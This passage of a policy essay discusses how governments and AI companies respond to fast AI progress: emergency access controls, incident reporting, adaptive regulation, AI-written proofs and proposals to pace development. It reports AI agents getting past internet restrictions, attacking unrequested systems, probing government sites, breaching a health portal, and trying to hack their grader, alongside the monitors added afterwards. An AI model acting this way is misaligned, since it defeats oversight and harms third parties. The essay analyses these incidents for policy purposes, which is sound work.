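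The government lifted the controls after 19 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5, the more powerful model, was at first available only to US organisations. The controls kept a model with a known weakness away from potential attackers, though nobody knows whether this prevented an attack. They also took a working tool away from all its legitimate users without notice. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic".

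The effects soon reached other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration agreed to a broad release on 8 July. The following week, the government was deciding which organisations would get new models early, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve private companies' releases.

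### What the emergency measures cost

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Two months later, outsiders still did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Developers planning a release therefore could not look up what the government would require, and customers could not judge how likely they were to lose access again.

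The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the same case after the summer's events. Conner, who also wrote the second piece, accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

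He objects that nobody outside the administration can check its reasons. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon decision to call the company a supply-chain risk, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials were responding to a danger or punishing an opponent. Under secret rules, he adds, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other. He wants Congress to require public disclosure of any restriction, let companies challenge it in court and possibly give itself the power to overturn it.

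Some secrecy is justified, because details of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers. But the department could have suspended access on 12 June and, within a week, published its legal reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, without describing the method. Officials had two months to write the framework, so urgency does not explain why companies' customers cannot read even a summary of it.

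### When nobody tells the government

A government cannot use its emergency powers if it does not know about the emergency. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

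If an agency learns of a security hole three months late, the hole stays open for more than three months, even if the agency can close it in a day. Better laws could have shortened this delay only by making someone report the breach or helping officials detect it. Other incidents also came to light slowly. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

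In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained that AI companies had not been fully open about such incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and a government response team ready before the next major incident. One model is the US banking rule that, since 2022, has required banks to tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. Shah notes that regulators wrote the rule after years of inconsistent informal reporting.

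In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The EU started work on its AI law in 2021, and one benefit is that the law already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

Companies cannot report incidents they have missed, so even with a reporting duty, whoever runs a sensitive portal still has to watch for intruders. The duty needs a threshold. If companies had to report every odd action by an agent immediately, officials would soon face the same flood of minor reports as the maintainers of open-source software. A short deadline for break-ins and a monthly summary of lesser problems would probably work better.

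### Rules that change with the evidence

Legislators who write a rule for a new technology have to guess how the technology will perform. Under adaptive regulation, officials start with a cautious rule and loosen or tighten it as evidence arrives, ideally at thresholds they set in advance.

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review describes the safeguards in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check only a weekly sample.

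If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, officials can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. If the first 500 are all correct, they can be 95% confident that it is below 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. These thresholds are probably acceptable for acne creams, which usually do limited harm if the AI chooses badly, but they would be far too low for blood thinners.

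The number of patients measures experience with the system, not its safety. For the pilot to adapt to evidence, officials also have to slow or reverse the loosening if physicians find too many errors, and they should set that limit beforehand. If Nolla switched to a new model after patient 450, the earlier results would be weak evidence about it, and the safest course would be to restart the count.

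On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, based on more than 270 million driverless miles.

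The ban can be reasonable despite Waymo's good average safety record, because an average over ordinary driving is poor evidence about rare situations such as a closed freeway. But if Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban will put some passengers in more dangerous cars. It also gives Waymo fewer chances to show in normal traffic that it has fixed the problem, so regulators have to decide what other evidence they would accept, such as trials with a human driver ready to take over.

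California removed permission for one kind of road and left the rest of the service running, whereas the Commerce Department aimed its June order at foreign users but shut down two models for everybody. A regulator can act more precisely if companies already hold permits with separate conditions and can show that they meet them. Both state schemes depend on mistakes being small enough to learn from, so they are a poor guide to regulating abilities that could cause a catastrophe the first time.

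### Who can test the models

Officials can adjust a rule to the evidence only if they have people who can produce or judge it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the Trump administration had dismissed some of the risks and had therefore done no preparatory work and hired none of the necessary experts. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Khan worked for a political rival, and his criticism is too sweeping, because the government's own testing centre, CAISI, could measure models' hacking skill. But the public cannot tell how much such tests influenced the decisions in June.

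The UK's AI Security Institute could test Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks partly because it had built them before the model existed. Germany has since set up its own AI security institute. Such institutes have to keep improving to stay useful. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

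The workload is also substantial. If six companies each released four important models a year, and a team needed the full 30 days for each, the government would need 720 team-days a year. Two teams working every day of the year could just cover this if the releases were evenly spaced. But releases cluster, as in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

Governments can leave more of the monitoring of AI safety to private auditors. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord contained no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum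 standards for technical safety controls by 31 January.

A four-week deadline is fast by government standards. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and all six companies will be looking for qualified people at the same time. An auditor chosen and paid by a company may also be reluctant to criticise it. Even an independent reviewer may not be able to publish everything it finds, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. A law could give auditors the right to publish certain findings, which a voluntary accord cannot guarantee.

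### Whether attention lasts

Officials often promise more after a crisis than they later carry out. So far, US attention to frontier AI has lasted longer than one might have expected. The bank meeting in April led to an order in June, an accord in September, a task force in October and deadlines in December. The bills in Congress became stricter over the same period. But new incidents kept raising concern, so we do not yet know how much of this activity would continue through a year without them.

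Emergency measures can become lasting ones if officials keep working on them. After criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline, in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration issued emergency rules on pipeline cybersecurity. Shah notes that the agency had to revise them repeatedly over the next two years because the first versions were not specific enough. The revisions were a drawback of acting quickly, but they also show that the agency did not lose interest once fuel was flowing again.

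Permanently funded staff, published procedures and legal duties are better signs of lasting preparation than meetings or pledges. By that standard the EU is ahead, despite its delays, because the AI Office has legal powers that do not depend on the goodwill of companies or of one administration. The United States has acted faster, but its main AI commitments are voluntary and a future president could revoke the June order. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and the sponsors of all three proposals will then have to start again. A bill will also need the president's agreement unless two-thirds of both houses support it.

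## Using AI to adapt faster

AI can help congressional staff draft a bill in an afternoon, but members of Congress still have to agree on it. In much of adaptation, AI can likewise speed up some steps greatly but barely affects others.

The hopeful argument is that each new model is also a better tool for the people who have to respond to it. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of flaws in its browser. If every institution could do something similar, adaptation would speed up along with AI instead of falling further behind.

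### How much faster a process can get

If AI speeds up a share s of a process by a factor of k and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much extra processors will speed up a program. Suppose a reform normally takes five years, and AI can do 60% of the work ten times as fast. Those three years of work shrink to 0.3 years, but the other two years remain, so the reform still takes 2.3 years. The table shows how long the same reform would take under other assumptions.

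| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 80% | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| 95% | 0.7 years | 0.3 years |

Once AI is doing 60% of the work ten times as fast, switching to an even faster model saves only about three months, while changing the process so that AI can help with 80% of it saves almost eleven.

Cutting the reform from five years to 2.3 would only just make up for the acceleration in AI progress, because AI time horizons now grow nearly as much in 2.3 years as they did in five years at the pre-2024 rate.

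The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that AI doesn't lengthen the remaining ones. The second assumption can easily fail, as it did when AI found software flaws faster than volunteers could check them.

Some steps are slow because they need people's consent. A model might accurately predict how residents would vote on a new power line, but the government would still need their permission. Deliberation also takes time, because people have to hear one another's arguments and may change their minds. Other steps are slow because they are physical. Someone has to install a hospital's new scanners, and a vaccine trial has to last long enough to show who falls ill.

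A few slow steps, such as waiting for a budget that opens once a year, exist only because of a rule, and an institution can change the rule without AI. Checking is harder to classify because it often needs scarce experts, but a computer can do most of it for some kinds of work.

### Proving that software cannot crash

Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any make it crash. Fuzzing can't show that a program has no bugs, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs that are just 100 bytes long. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input at once. It used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code.

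In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a response to AI that can easily find and exploit bugs.

The two companies started with fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing programme for open-source software. They turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement that the program would finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB. Claude then wrote a proof, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, accepted or rejected it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered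 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. That is too much for anyone to read, but an ordinary program can check it. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that proofs suit AI well because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. AI therefore speeds up the writing, and the checker does work that would otherwise take people years.

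Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One bug in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files, let certain inputs make the program write beyond its allotted memory.

### What the proofs assume

The new proofs establish much less about each program than the seL4 proof, which shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. Claude's proofs would still hold if a library returned wrong answers, as long as it didn't crash. The proofs also apply only to the tested entry points. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, they cover only the repaired version.

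Each proof is about a program running on a simplified computer, a mathematical model of Linux and the RISC-V processor design. The program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory and includes all the code it needs. Claude worked on compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so people don't have to trust the software that produced them. But RISC-V is much less common than x86, which most desktop computers and servers use. Compiling the same library for x86 produces different instructions, which need a new proof. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two firms believe is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running on Linux.

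A valid proof may not hold on a real machine if its model of the processor or of Linux is wrong. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved. Testing remains useful after a proof. In another experiment that OpenNET describes, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, with a proof that it followed Python's rules. The interpreter's results matched those of standard Python on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs. The roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases that the proof had not ruled out.

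Stating what a program should do is often harder than proving that it does so. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes tests in which AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on grammar but only about 46% on agreement with the code. For one system, Claude more or less reproduced a description from a well-known research paper. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this difficulty by working directly from compiled code and choosing a property that is easy to state, such as "this program never crashes". It is harder to define "this program pays every claimant the right benefit", because that depends on legislation that people may interpret differently.

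In November Google DeepMind tackled harder properties in the code behind the messaging app Signal, such as whether messages stay secret after a later break-in. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people still have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, a careful expert could read the trusted part in 130 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work, while the whole proof would take about 16 years.

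*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal-methods firm Galois, argues that AI can make verification cheap enough to prove that software has no flaws. Galois hopes that security will then no longer depend on a race to patch the next one. The firm would benefit from more interest in verification, but its hope is plausible for components with clear rules, such as encryption. It is less plausible for whole systems, and even a flawless library won't protect a server if the owner never installs it.

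### Which problems can wait for better AI

If AI can already do in weeks what used to take experts years, people may reasonably ask whether to leave other hard problems to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and focus now on building it and making sure it does what they intend. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this makes sense for some problems. For example, if AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, extra money spent now on searching for drugs by hand will make little difference later.

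Some problems arise before AI can solve them or before people have good reason to trust its advice. Suppose a group of officials uses moderately capable AI to run an army of drones and seizes control of a country. A later model might be able to work out how to restore democracy, but the group would control that model too. Citizens and legislators therefore have to limit who can command such an army before anyone builds it.

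Other problems have to be solved early because the opportunity to solve them disappears. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever of them develops it first. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, and the agreement would give the winner 80% of the resources and the loser 20%. Suppose too that each country values a share x of the resources at √x, because the first few per cent matter more to it than the last few. Without an agreement, the winner keeps everything, so each country expects a value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With one, each expects 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.67, so both should sign. Once one country has won, sharing would reduce its value from 1 to about 0.89, so it would have no selfish reason to agree.

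The winner would have the same reason to break an agreement it had signed. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a binding agreement, but it is hard to see who could enforce one against a country with that much power. Their example is better as an explanation of why timing matters than as evidence that such a deal would work.

Waiting can also delay an ordinary reform. Suppose the five-year reform has to be ready in four years, and the AI that could speed up 60% of the work arrives in two. If officials wait for the AI before starting, they finish after 4.3 years, which is too late. If they spend those two years on the work that AI can't speed up, they need another 0.3 years for the rest and finish after 2.3. They can't always choose this order, because people can't consent to a plan before it exists. But they can hire and train staff, replace old equipment and settle who will make the final decision.

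Early work is wasted if the problem turns out differently from what people expected, as Collingridge warned. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they would like a few people to study it. The work most worth starting early takes a long time and will be useful in many possible futures.

### AI tools for public decisions

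Governments could use AI to check claims, forecast the effects of a policy or look for compromises between opposing groups. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But good advice helps only if politicians listen to it. They can already consult impartial experts, but often choose advisers for their loyalty instead.

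Many officials have also been slow to get AI tools. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, found that job advertisements in the US private sector were four times as likely to involve AI as those in the public sector. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. She attributes the slow adoption to a shortage of technical staff, complicated purchasing rules and old computer systems. Officials also risk blame if an experiment fails and gain little if it succeeds. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal adoption had sped up but that a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of it.

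Slow adoption can lead to reckless adoption later. An agency that has avoided AI for years may suddenly need it in a crisis, when it has no time to test the tools and no staff who know the tools' weaknesses. Vaintrob therefore wants agencies to start earlier and to make adoption safer. They could accept one another's approval of a product and apply lighter rules to low-risk uses. She also suggests teams of outside AI experts who could join an agency in an emergency.

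A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* on the forum LessWrong objected that an agency would still have to adopt any outside solution during the crisis. Getting several levels of approval, signing a purchase contract and training employees might take the agency as long as developing its own tools. The objection is sound, but it is mainly a reason to complete the approvals, contracts and training beforehand. An emergency team that already has security clearance and has practised with the agency's staff could start work the same day.

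Relying on AI in a crisis is dangerous because people have the least time to check its advice and may not find out for months whether it was right. Wrong advice misled the doctors in the X-ray experiment, and it would probably mislead ministers too. The danger grows if everyone consults the same model. Suppose five agencies each get advice that is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong at once is under 1%. If all five ask the same model and get the same answer, the chance is 10%, and their agreement may make ministers more confident in the mistake.

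Agencies can reduce this risk by getting some advice from people or from a very different model. They can also use AI mainly for answers that staff can check quickly. For instance, AI could list every hospital that uses a faulty device, and staff could confirm a sample by phone. A recommendation to close the borders is much harder to check in time.

AI may help most in a crisis by giving people longer to think. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations, believed that the Americans would have chosen a very different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. A government with only 24 hours to decide might normally need 18 of them to gather the facts, leaving six for discussion. If AI cut the gathering to three hours and staff spent another three checking the results, ministers would have 18 hours to discuss what to do.

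## Slowing or staging AI progress to gain time

Some steps in adaptation stay slow even with AI's help. People can gain time for those steps by slowing AI development or by controlling how new abilities reach the public. Proposals to "slow down" cover several different policies.

| Approach | What developers do | What slows down | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Give a new model to a few users first, then to more | The spread of a capability | Development of stronger models |
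| Iterative deployment | Release models often, in small steps | Nothing, but society starts learning earlier | Development and spread |
| Pacing | Limit how fast capabilities grow | Development | The spread of existing capabilities |
| Pause | Stop development for a period | Development, among those who take part | The spread of existing capabilities, and everyone else's development |

Slowing the spread of AI tools and slowing their development help with different problems. A bank that has to repair its software before criminals get a new hacking tool needs the tool to spread slowly, while a legislature whose rules are always a year behind the best models needs development to slow down.

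### Staged release since 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers tested how convincing readers found the text and whether extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

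In August, before the nine months were over, two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power. It is also unclear whether the delay did any good, since GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the parameters private and let approved customers use the model on OpenAI's servers. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021. This kind of access is easier to control because a company can cut off a customer at any time.

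In 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for a more definite purpose, to give defenders a head start. The value of such a delay depends on how fast defenders work. At the rate open-source maintainers have been patching the flaws Anthropic reported, a two-week delay like Z.ai's would allow roughly 46 repairs.

### Iterative deployment and models the public has not seen

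OpenAI has long argued for releasing models gradually instead of developing a very powerful one in secret. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening. Frequent releases also make each change smaller. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months and tenfold in a year, so people who get a new model every quarter have much less to adjust to each time than people who get one every year. Gradual release also lets people make their early mistakes with weaker models.

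OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for learning through use. It describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May. When staff started using the model, it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access and then posted them on a public website.

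OpenAI suspended staff access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When it replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious case of the model getting round the safeguards in the several weeks since.

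This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. But it was OpenAI's own staff who learned from that use, and outsiders read about it only in July, after the company was satisfied that it had fixed the problem. The episode therefore supports cautious use inside a company more than public release, and it provides little evidence that society is adapting in small steps.

Critics object that iterative deployment cannot prepare the public for models that only the laboratories have. How serious this is depends partly on whether the delay between internal use and public release is growing. If the public always gets each model four months after the staff do, it still sees the same small steps, and criminals have to wait as well. If a company keeps its models private for a year and then releases the latest one, users get a year's progress at once.

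Even a constant gap between internal and released models is a problem when dangers arise inside the company. An agent can escape its restrictions before any customer has heard of it, and METR needed data on unreleased models to establish that progress at Anthropic had undergone a lasting acceleration. Companies could partly address this objection by publishing what they learn about a model when staff start using it, whether or not they intend to release it.

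Sharing results can also help rivals. The public website in OpenAI's example hosted a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew its model's entry, but other contestants had already seen the method. At least six later record entries cited it, including one produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Over the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, Hugging Face being a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the system grading their work. Separately, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it was still developing, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy.

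*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. When it described the pause on 18 August, a significant number of other jobs were still waiting for more secure systems. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources towards safety.

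OpenAI used the two weeks to better isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring. If the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the job unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI said the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

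A second pause followed within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it lasted from 20 September to 1 October and was prompted by a research model that had gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that agents had examined government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and staff can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt.

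The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop expensive training at short notice and start again. They also show that two weeks can be too little time for repairs, since another model got out about a month after OpenAI described its new safeguards. They are weak evidence about longer or shared pauses, because OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and no rival had to stop with it.

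### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks slowing AI made little sense when campaigners proposed it in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind about slowing AI after it began to speed up its own development and after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that in six to 12 months, a group of agents like the one in that incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

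Amodei's September plan has three steps. Each frontier company would let independent evaluators work inside it, with roughly the access of an employee, to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since started working with evaluators. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two spent on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger.

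On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

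The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. In a hypothetical example, each new model takes eight months of research at today's speed and doubles the speed of research once staff can use it.

| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | Month 8 | Month 8 |
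| B | Month 12 | Month 13 |
| C | Month 14 | Month 16 |
| D | Month 15 | Month 18 |

A waiting period hardly matters while models take a long time to build, because staff can use each new model for most of the work on the next. It matters much more once AI has made research fast. In the example, researchers take two months instead of one to build model D because they can't use model C to help.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei said the company would mainly use this time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend.

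The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures, from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), are medians of very wide ranges.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
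| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The longer wait is assumed to start in January 2027 and cover every small model improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The gain is small because research continues during the delay.

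### Altman and Brockman's limits, and how to measure them

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. But a company would have to show its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

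According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where to set that limit, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not. These are the hardest parts to agree on, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get every frontier developer to accept the same scheme.

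OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n words or parts of words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. A model's perplexity falls as it gives the correct words higher probabilities. A model that gave each correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November, even though they help competitors judge its progress.

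Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, so it misses much of what makes models capable. Companies could easily game the limit. It would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after the first stage and would not count towards the limit. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase rewards without doing the intended work, so the limit might make models less safe at a given level of ability.

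Open-weight models allow a rough test of the first drawback. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares models that predict text equally well. Their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the recent speed of progress, which would bring it close to its pace before reasoning models. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit did not cover.

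Even so, halving the speed of AI progress would help institutions a great deal if the slowdown lasted. During a two-year rule-making process, the best time horizon would grow about tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

### The case for a longer slowdown

Lifland welcomes much of Amodei's plan but thinks it is far too weak. He does not expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, even with AI's help. He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress. The United States is nowhere near that many years ahead of China, so the slowdown probably needs an international agreement.

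The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China is determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they need to stay ahead, while the government tries to slow China down.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. If good engineering and another year or two are enough, a domestic slowdown could work, and a pause of many years would waste much of AI's benefit. If the problem needs many years, a slowdown of a few months will hardly change the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Nobody has solved the problem yet,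 so there is no good evidence of how long it will take, which is a reason to prefer measures that people can extend.

They also disagree about what to limit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and that these documents should eventually be as thorough as those for aircraft. Lifland thinks the science of assessing AI risk is too immature for this to work well now, so he prefers to cap the computing power companies can use for AI research. Inspectors can count computer chips more easily than judge an argument about a model's motives, though a cap would also slow harmless research.

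A cap on research has another advantage over a halt to large training runs. During a halt, better methods pile up, and companies can use them all at once when it ends. They then quickly make up much of the lost time, as the tiny effect of Anthropic's six-week delay suggests. A lasting pause therefore has to slow algorithmic progress (the discovery of better ways to train and run models) as well as training. Computer chips also pile up during a pause. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a global, enforced and long-lasting pause, including a halt to making some kinds of computing hardware, would reduce risk significantly. He thought such a pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious danger.

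### Objections to slowing down

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and wants shared rules for this reason. Countries face the same risk. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were about four months behind the frontier in general ability. If only American companies adopted the 60-to-90-day wait, they could lose most of that lead.

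The lead might shrink more slowly than this suggests, because followers learn from leaders. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Anthropic's answers, as US officials allege, it would have had less to copy if Anthropic had moved more slowly. Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and he welcomes a new hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. These measures could let the United States slow down for months and keep its lead, but they would not be enough for a slowdown of many years.

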